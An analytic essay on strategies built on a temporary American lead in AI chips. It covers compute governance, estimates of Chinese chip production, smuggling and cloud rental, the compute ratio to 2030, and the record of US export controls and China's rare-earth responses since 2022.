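# Strategies that rely on a temporary American advantage in AI chips

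## What AI hardware leverage is and how it could be converted into something lasting

AI hardware leverage is a state's ability to change another state's behaviour by granting, withholding or setting conditions on access to advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them. The United States holds most of it today, together with a few allies whose firms still perform some steps in chip production better than anyone else. Many analysts expect this position to weaken as China builds its own chip industry. Several AI policy proposals are therefore based on a window, the period in which the leverage is still strong enough to obtain something. Under these proposals, the United States would use the window to obtain a system for tracking chips, an international agreement on AI development, or more time for AI safety research.

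### Why advanced AI depends on a few chipmakers

Training an AI model consists largely of multiplications and additions, too many for ordinary processors to finish in a useful time. AI chips perform many of these operations at once. A single chip is still far too slow, so developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) connect tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in data centres. Running the finished model for users takes additional chips. Researchers and developers call all this computing power "compute".

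Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and had grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Developers have kept buying more because performance improves fairly predictably with compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that the record size for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that chips and computing time take up more than half of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

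Very few firms can supply these chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, all American, design most of them, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. A design is a set of files describing the chip's physical layout, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. Most designers send these files to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, along with several Japanese firms, supply much of the other equipment.

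An export control requires a firm to get its government's permission before selling certain goods abroad. American chip controls, which Washington has tightened and loosened several times since October 2022, limit what Chinese companies can buy now. The United States also works with the Netherlands and Japan to control exports of chipmaking equipment, and these controls affect what Chinese factories will be able to make later. Controls on components can matter as much as controls on equipment. Epoch AI identifies one component, high-bandwidth memory, as the main limit on how many chips Huawei can produce in 2026.

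A company that cannot import chips into its own country can still use them through remote access, which means renting them in a data centre abroad. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, notes that American controls have more recently expanded to cover such cloud services.

### Denying chips, selling them on conditions, and overseeing production

A state that controls the supply of chips can refuse to sell them to a rival. This works better with hardware than with the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas an algorithm is easy to copy once its inventors publish it. Refusing to sell slows a rival down, and it can also change the rival's policy if the rival believes that some concession would restore the supply. If Beijing expects a ban to be permanent, it has no reason to offer concessions and a strong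 reason to build substitutes.

The same state can also attach conditions to its chip sales. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, collects the conditions that analysts have suggested. Some concern AI, such as requiring a buyer to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, report AI incidents, or keep a register of its chips. Others are diplomatic, such as military basing rights or votes at the United Nations. In one early case, G42, an Emirati technology company that wanted American chips through a partnership with Microsoft, reportedly divested from Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment.

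It is hard to know how much to ask for. Winter-Levy warns that if Washington asks for too little, it gives away a strategic technology for minor concessions, and if it asks for too much, buyers turn to China. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that American businesspeople in the Gulf had told her visiting group "again and again" that the US government did not realise how much it could ask for in return for compute. This evidence is second-hand, but it comes from people who might be expected to want fewer conditions on trade.

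A government that controls chip production also has leverage that doesn't depend on withholding chips or bargaining over them. It can learn how many chips exist and where they went, and it can require particular features in new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how two governments might check each other's AI activities. It recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to find and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, or the chips could report their own location. The paper also argues that export controls help, because fewer governments have to take part if compute stays in few countries.

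These uses of leverage interfere with one another. Oversight of production covers only chips made in the overseen factories, and Huawei now has its chips made through a separate Chinese manufacturing chain. The more firmly the United States denies chips to China, the larger the share of Chinese compute that will come from factories not subject to American tracking rules.

### What a lead in compute does and does not give

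Leverage acts only on chips that a buyer has yet to receive, but this is not a serious weakness because the world's stock of compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At a steady rate of 2.5, the latest year's sales make up 60 percent of all the compute ever sold, and the latest two years' sales 84 percent. A country that stopped receiving or making chips would keep the ones it had, but its share of the world total would fall to 40 percent of its former level after one year and 16 percent after two. The effect on working data centres would come a little later because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes, chips can take time to install after delivery.

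Even a brief relaxation of export controls would weaken the American advantage after the controls returned, because a later ban would not recover chips already sold. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

A lead in compute is also different from a lead in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put American compute at roughly ten times China's but still predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. This is possible because even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. RAND compares the situation to a country with few factories, which can still make one flagship product but cannot run many product lines or serve a large market. Scarce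 compute therefore limits how many companies work at the frontier, how many experiments they can try and how many users they can serve. The gap between the best models has stayed much narrower than the gap in chips. In September 2026 the economics blog Noahpinion still ranked American models ahead, but it noted that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had beaten Anthropic's Mythos on one measure of hacking ability.

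A strategy for gaining time can be judged by lead time, the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of two rival AI powers, divides the follower's progress into its own research, which grows with its compute, and diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month (about 11 percent in Gan's example). When the follower is six months behind, diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress at the start. Gan derived that figure from illustrative assumptions, not measurements. If it is roughly right, chip controls act directly on the smaller part of the follower's progress, and the larger part depends on how well the leader guards its methods.

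### From compute governance to strategies of leverage

Sastry and colleagues' paper of February 2024 is a central text of compute governance, the use of chips to govern AI. It bases its case on four properties of computing hardware: large computing sites are detectable, owners can exclude others from using chips, anyone can count chips and measure their performance, and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. Data, algorithms and talent have most of these properties to a lesser degree. The paper argues that these properties could help governments see who is building what, steer compute towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules. Its illustrative policies include an international chip registry and deliberate changes to the overall pace of AI progress. It presents these as tools for governments in general. One risk it lists is that controls give their targets an incentive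 to evade them or build separate supply chains.

American policy had by then narrowed. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, traces the export controls to compute governance and a Washington doctrine of "choke point technologies". It argues that a general worry about the misuse of AI turned during 2021 and 2022 into an effort to hold back China. The essay calls this a mistake that has cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and blocked any global safety regime, since such a regime cannot work without Chinese participation.

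In December 2024 Winter-Levy sorted the American debate over AI exports into three strategies. Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced chips and models within a small group of allies. Supporters of diffusion want to sell widely and quickly, so that foreign markets settle on American technology before China can offer an alternative. Supporters of leverage take a position between the two and want to sell country by country in return for concessions.

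The disagreement between supporters of control and supporters of diffusion is largely about timing. If AI will transform economies and militaries within a few years, even a short delay for a rival is valuable. If it will spread over decades, as electricity did, how widely a country uses the technology matters more, and export bans mostly shrink its own firms' markets. Supporters of diffusion cite Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery at home during the Industrial Revolution, which they say ended up helping its competitors.

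All three camps accept that the American advantage may be temporary, but they draw different conclusions. Supporters of control think preserving the lead is enough to justify the controls. Supporters of diffusion see a chance to capture markets, and supporters of leverage want to extract concessions now, before Chinese production makes American chips less valuable. Proposals to convert the advantage into something lasting come mainly from the leverage view. But Winter-Levy would have the United States bargain with countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, whereas an agreement to limit AI development would need China, the country the controls are meant to restrain.

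### Four premises

Every strategy that relies on a temporary American advantage in AI chips assumes that the leverage exists, that it will erode, that its holder can exchange it for something else, and that what the holder gains will outlast it.

There is strong evidence that the United States has an advantage. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Feith (2026), arguing for tighter controls in Senate testimony, cited an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year. But these figures measure a gap in supply, which becomes leverage only if it influences the Chinese government's decisions. China can also apply pressure, and has responded to American controls by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical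 minerals. The Asia Society now describes export controls as "a two-way leverage contest".

The argument works only if the American advantage erodes neither too slowly nor too quickly. Nobody would need to hurry if it were going to last for decades, and there would be no time to build a tracking system or negotiate a treaty if it were going to vanish within months. The decline may also be uneven. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall further behind Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory alone. In that case, waiting a year or two might do little harm, but waiting longer might do a great deal.

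Exchanging the leverage for something else, or conversion, could take three forms:

- **Tracking.** While few firms make advanced chips, the United States and its allies would require registration of new chips and features that report where they are, so that governments can still locate compute after other producers have caught up.
- **Agreement.** The United States would offer chips, or threaten to withhold them, to bring China into a deal with verification (checks that do not depend on trust), such as the one drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which the two countries lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability.
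- **Time.** The United States would protect its compute lead and then spend part of it, slowing its own developers for the sake of safety research while no rival is close enough to overtake them.

Whether the results would last differs in each case. Developers have typically stopped training frontier models on a given chip about four years after its release, so a tracking system would last only if each new generation of chips included it. Extra time for safety research would run out, leaving only what the researchers had learned.

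Gan has tried to calculate how long an agreement to pause AI development would remain worth keeping, using Plan A as the test case. Plan A is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China come to terms in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Installed compute keeps growing during such a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other side has to respond. In Gan's main example, the deal remains worth keeping for both countries until month 18.9 of a planned 60-month pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8. Gan assumed the payoffs behind these numbers, and different assumptions would change the dates. Gan also calculates how much a chip advantage slows a follower. One that is six months behind needs twelve months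 to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

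## How quickly the leverage erodes

A simple measure of the American advantage is the compute ratio, which divides the compute available to American firms by that available to Chinese firms, counting chips from all sources. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, a ratio of 5, and projected that those shares would hold through 2027. In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly 7 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. These estimates are too rough to establish that the ratio has risen, but they show no sign of a decline.

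Chinese companies have six ways to reduce the American advantage in AI chips or make it matter less. They can use chips from Chinese factories, smuggle American ones, rent them abroad or buy them under licence. They can also get more out of each chip with better algorithms, or train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). These methods are becoming available at different speeds and do not all weaken the same kind of leverage.

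### Chinese chip production

In the long run China's own factories matter most, because their chips weaken American power to deny compute, bargain over it and trace it. Their output is still small. Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would have the same processing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would then have less than 4 percent of the total processing power of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

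*2028* (2026), a paper by the American AI developer Anthropic that argues for tighter controls, cites a similar estimate, which puts Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures match the high case in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis from December 2025. For that case, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, well above what most analysts expected. McGuire's median case gives Huawei less than 3 percent, falling to 1 percent by 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in the controls, but it cited the estimate less favourable to its argument.

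Some estimates are even lower. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei at less than 1 percent of its American competitors' output, although it counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips. *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 large processors from Chinese factories in 2026, a little over half the number of chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

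The main disagreement in the other direction is over how many processors the factories can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 a month in 2027. If Huawei's AI processors took all of that capacity, SMIC could make tens of millions of them a year. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a House committee, cites a Nikkei report that Chinese factories plan to go from 20,000 advanced wafers a year to 100,000 a year. Annualized, the starting figures differ by a factor of more than twenty, so one of the two must use a different definition or the wrong unit.

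For now, though, memory constrains Huawei more than processors do. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese makers. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and most of the others depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, barely more than its total for 2026, while Nvidia's output approaches 100 million.

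Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about Chinese memory. It reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is now shipping memory as advanced as what SK Hynix sold in 2024, and calls the gap "one cycle, not one decade". CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts CXMT three to four years behind. Both compare how advanced the memory is. On quantity, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028.

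As memory becomes less scarce, Huawei's weaker processors will hold it back more. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and its transistors are about half as dense as TSMC's. Epoch AI expects that difference to persist through 2030. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, according to a Reuters report that Chan cites, but commercial use is probably years away. Meanwhile, Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, but RAND calculated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, with more electricity and harder engineering. Software is another obstacle. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

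Huawei's published roadmap is the closest thing to an official Chinese forecast. It relies on stacking layers of processors, a technique Huawei plans to bring to its AI chips in 2030. Huawei aims to use it to match, by 2031, the density of chips made in a far more advanced factory. Nvidia plans to stack denser layers two years before Huawei does, so Huawei may not catch up. But stacking still gives China a way to improve its chips, because American and allied controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together.

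Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for China, in which its capacity to make high-bandwidth memory grows eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but more than ten times what Huawei could make in 2028 with Chinese memory alone. Chinese factories may therefore do little to erode the American lead before 2028, but a great deal in the two years after that.

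### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Until Chinese factories can supply more, Chinese companies will depend heavily on American chips. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of alleged smuggling, counts diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, equal to a quarter of what China had legally imported or made at home. The true figure could be lower, because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, or higher, because some smuggling has surely gone unnoticed.

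*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the flow of restricted Nvidia chips into China is large and has grown. It reports that chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. Part of the evidence comes from customs statistics. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then on to China appears in China's figures for imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports as exports to China.

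Many of these are ordinary servers that no export control prohibits. But the average price of those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia jumped to between $350,000 and $450,000 in 2026, which suggests AI servers. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. The inference from prices is reasonable, but it does not show how many chips were shipped.

Estimates of smuggling vary even more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. In the second case, smuggled chips would supply about two-thirds of China's new compute. Epoch AI's count implies that smuggled chips made up about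 a fifth of the chips China had acquired by the end of 2025.

Smuggling makes chips harder to withhold and to trace. It weakens American bargaining power less, because a company that depends on smugglers would still gain from a reliable legal supply.

Chinese companies may get more compute through remote access than through smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian-language report based on the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign compute they use over the internet at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be raising China's total by more than 60 percent. These figures are hard to check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two independent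 estimates of China's total compute came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it treats the number as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, partly because it's unclear how much China rents.

Renting chips remotely was legal for years because American controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency was mapping the practice in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it. The Commerce Department then issued a rule to restrict it, and Kurland (2026) led a discussion of the rule in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), the rule also requires licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

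Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. But it is too early to measure how much rented compute Chinese companies have lost. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

Rented chips weaken the power to deny compute only as long as the government allows the rental. The owner can cut off a customer at any time, and the chips stay in places where American or allied officials can count them. A Chinese company that trains its best models on rented American chips is more exposed to American pressure than one that owns its hardware.

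Licensed sales to China have so far made less difference than the number of approvals suggests. After the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in these records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, are marked "Approved, not shipped". The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China.

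An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so if most of the approved chips are H200s, their combined processing power would roughly equal that of Huawei's entire 2026 output. Delivering them would weaken the US ability to deny compute, and granting licences without conditions also gives up some bargaining power in return for sales revenue alone.

### Better algorithms and distillation

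Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, so a chip count alone doesn't measure it. Chan describes several methods that Chinese developers have used to get more out of scarce hardware. For example, their models often activate only a small part of the network for each piece of text, or store numbers less precisely to save memory.

Better algorithms would shrink the American advantage if Chinese developers were more efficient than American ones, but Astral Codex Ten finds no strong evidence that they are, and notes that advances in one country soon reach the other. Anthropic goes further, arguing that better algorithms favour whoever has more compute, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that produce them. On either view, better algorithms don't necessarily lower the ratio of American to Chinese effective compute.

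Better algorithms lower the amount of compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability. If the requirement halved every year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute would still be behind, but it could build something it couldn't have built before. Better algorithms therefore make it harder to deny a rival a particular dangerous capability, even when the leading country can stay ahead. They also make tracing harder, because inspectors would have to look for smaller groups of chips.

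Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, lets a developer skip part of the research. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. Chan agrees that the practice is serious but argues that it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and points to original research that Chinese laboratories have published. Neither measures how much of China's progress comes from distillation, so its contribution is the least certain of the six.

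Chip controls affect distillation only indirectly. Anthropic argues that a laboratory still needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so a low enough limit on chips would hinder distillation too. Otherwise, preventing distillation is up to the companies that run the American models. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter article from late November, that Washington and the American laboratories had acted against smuggling, renting and distillation that month.

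### Two scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group has tried to add up the hardware channels and compare the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms from all sources. This measure is close to the compute ratio but leaves out American firms' data centres abroad. Rhodium calculates it under two American policies.

The transactional policy makes deals with Beijing and routes Chinese remote access through large American cloud companies. The ratio then peaks at 7 in 2027 and declines. Strict enforcement closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. What happens after that depends on how well China expands its own chip production:

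| Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2030, transactional policy | Ratio in 2030, strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Expands slowly | 5 | 17 |
| Expands successfully | 3 | 5 |

Rhodium Group's ratio of 6 or 7 covers all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including older imports and American chips that they smuggle, rent or buy. It is therefore compatible with the estimate that Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, which compares only one year's production at the two companies. The difference shows how much of China's compute still comes from American designs. If the American total in 2027 is about the same under both policies, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 40 percent less compute that year than the transactional policy would.

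American policy has the largest effect on China's compute in 2030 if Chinese chip production expands slowly. In that case, Chinese firms would have more than three times as much compute under the transactional policy as under strict enforcement. If production expands successfully, they would have less than twice as much.

On the table's numbers, strict enforcement does no worse than leniency by 2030, even if it pushes China to build its own industry faster, as critics often object. Suppose strictness causes Chinese production to succeed and leniency would have kept it slow. The ratio in 2030 is 5 either way. Strictness could do worse after 2030, because the United States would then face a large Chinese industry that it could no longer restrain by withholding chips.

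Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and because influence within the White House keeps shifting.

### Why there is no single deadline

The power to deny compute looks secure for about two years if the United States enforces its rules, and it may even grow in 2027. Forecasts for 2030 range from 3 to 17, which is too wide a range to plan on any particular figure.

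Bargaining power could run out sooner, because it depends on how much the Chinese government wants American chips as well as how few it has. Nvidia held at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023. By 2025, Chinese designers had nearly 41 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Chinese designers can have a large share of sales in China and still supply a tiny share of the world's compute, because few chips are available to buy there. But those sales give Huawei and its suppliers money to expand, and give Beijing a reason to protect them from American competition.

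Beijing has already turned away some American chips, including the H20, a weaker version of the H200 that Nvidia made for China. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better ones. If so, Beijing would still make concessions for American chips. Executives at Chinese AI companies say they badly need more compute, and Anthropic quotes one who said the effect of being supplied with controlled American chips would be "huge, really huge". But the executives do not set Chinese policy. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching human-level AI first, and policymakers with that aim would concede less for the very large numbers of chips that frontier training requires. Beijing might concede more if its leaders came to believe that the most advanced models would decide the balance of power.

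The ability to trace chips is already partly gone. Two careful estimates of China's total compute are reliable only to within a factor of ten, so a government that wanted to verify an agreement would not know how many chips to expect. Strict enforcement would raise the compute ratio but make tracing even harder, because more of China's chips would come from its own factories. Under Rhodium Group's transactional policy, China would have more chips, but many would sit in American companies' data centres, where the owner knows the customer and can end the service. A government that wants to stay far ahead would therefore prefer strict enforcement, while one that wants to see and influence what China does with its compute has some reason to prefer the transactional policy.

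### Will the window be open when AI becomes dangerous?

A temporary advantage in chips is useful only if it coincides with the danger it is meant to prevent. Anthropic expects transformative AI, systems powerful enough to change economies and the balance of military power, by 2028. If that is right, Chinese factories will still be supplying very little when it arrives, and the American advantage will depend mostly on enforcement against smuggling and renting. Anthropic thinks that closing those channels and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability. Wang puts the current lead at six to nine months, so without such measures a dangerous capability that appeared first in an American laboratory might appear in a Chinese one within a year.

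How long the United States needs its lead in chips depends on how abruptly the danger comes. Rhodium Group describes a disagreement about the effects of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build their own successors without human help. Some analysts expect it to give the leader a decisive advantage within months. If they are right, the American lead must be large at one particular moment, perhaps quite soon. Others, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, expect it to be one more step in ordinary progress. In that case the United States would need an advantage for many years, one that outlasts the growth of Chinese production at the end of the decade.

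Astral Codex Ten expects China to overcome its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s. If AI becomes dangerous only then, the American advantage in chips may be gone before anyone needs it. The same problem could affect the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the two countries reach terms in 2029 and begin the pause in 2035. The United States would probably still have chips to bargain with in 2029, although China could replace more of them than it can now. By 2035, the threat of withholding chips might no longer be enough to hold China to the agreement.

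## What American chip controls have achieved since 2022 and how China responded

The United States has used its leverage over chips for four years, long enough to compare the theory with what has happened. Any plan to convert that leverage into something lasting has to consider what Washington has obtained by withholding or releasing chips, and whether withholding them has made China need them less.

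### Denial without a price, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China AI chips above a set level of performance and equipment for making advanced chips. BIS tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls since 2022 as expanding "in fits and starts" but in one direction.

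Washington did not offer to lift these controls in exchange for anything. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy in the Biden White House and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, discussed their purpose in a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He recalled that in 2022 people most easily understood the argument that the chips ran computers for nuclear modelling and weapons design, although such work needs too few chips for export controls to affect it much. The wider aim, set by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, was to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Chhabra contrasted this with an older rule of thumb, popular after the Soviet collapse, that a rival could buy technology two generations old.

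No obvious concession would persuade a government that wants the largest possible lead to give up part of it. So the first two years of controls tested whether the United States could slow China's access to compute, but not whether it could trade that access for concessions.

The controls affected hardware more than models. In July 2026 Chhabra, like Wang, estimated the American lead in frontier models at only six to nine months (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Chhabra thought the lead would have been 12 to 18 months without distillation.

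The effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual progress and the progress it would have made if it could have bought chips freely, which nobody can observe. Chhabra argues that with free access China would be much closer to the United States in AI, because it already has the engineers, electricity and capital. That is plausible, though Chhabra helped to make the policy and works for a company that competes with Chinese developers.

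Enforcement was also poor. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, lists problems including a black market in Nvidia chips and a compliance failure at TSMC that let Huawei obtain millions of advanced chips. The TSMC case makes Chinese self-reliance harder to judge, because some of Huawei's apparent progress came from chips made in Taiwan.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

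In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled the export of some model weights. Close allies could have bought chips freely, while China would have remained shut out. Most other countries would have faced caps, which companies could have exceeded if their data centres met American security standards.

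This was the closest that American chip policy has come to offering compute in exchange for commitments about AI. Third countries would have made the commitments, which concerned the theft of models and the diversion of chips, not the safety of the models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner governments. It then negotiated chip deals with individual countries, beginning with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but it received nothing in exchange for the withdrawal itself from the many countries that the caps would have limited. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear during those eighteen months which parts still applied.

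### H20 and H200 licences

In April 2025 the US government required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China even the H20, a chip that fell within the 2023 limits. Sales stopped, but the government reversed its decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal to restore supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the chip. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the much more powerful H200, from which the government would take a 25 percent share.

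The H200 licences required exporters to have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, and buyers to show that they had safeguards against military use. These conditions applied to companies, and the US government did not ask the Chinese government to allow inspections of its data centres or to require safety tests of Chinese models.

Beijing was less eager for the chips than this approach assumed. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, citing American proposals to put location tracking into chips. Officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20. Later that year the government reportedly told data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips.

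Chinese demand for the H200 has also been weak. Nvidia has said that the licences it received in May 2026 have not generated much interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed "a paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

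These statements seem inconsistent with the applications to send China 3.4 million chips, since exporters evidently expected a large market. If Chinese companies wanted the chips but did not order them, the most likely explanation is pressure from their own government. A seller cannot get much from a government that tells its companies not to buy.

### The affiliates rule and rare earths

China's strongest response to chip controls has been to restrict its mineral exports. It dominates the refining of rare earths, metals needed for powerful magnets and many electronic parts, and the production of gallium and germanium, which are used in specialised semiconductors. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. In December 2024, the day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the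 United States. In April 2025 it extended licensing to seven rare earths, this time in response to American tariffs.

The largest confrontation came in autumn 2025. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American goods to foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List, but listed Chinese companies could avoid this restriction by buying through subsidiaries. On 29 September BIS issued the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the licence requirement to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later China announced far broader rare-earth controls, which covered even some goods made abroad with Chinese materials.

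Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then agreed to a truce in which each side suspended its new measure for a year. This is the clearest exchange of an American technology control for a Chinese concession, though it included no terms on AI. It is hard to count as a gain for Washington, which suspended a six-week-old rule in return for relief from a threat that China had made after the rule appeared. On minerals, Washington was roughly back where it had been in early September, and the subsidiaries restricted by the rule could buy again.

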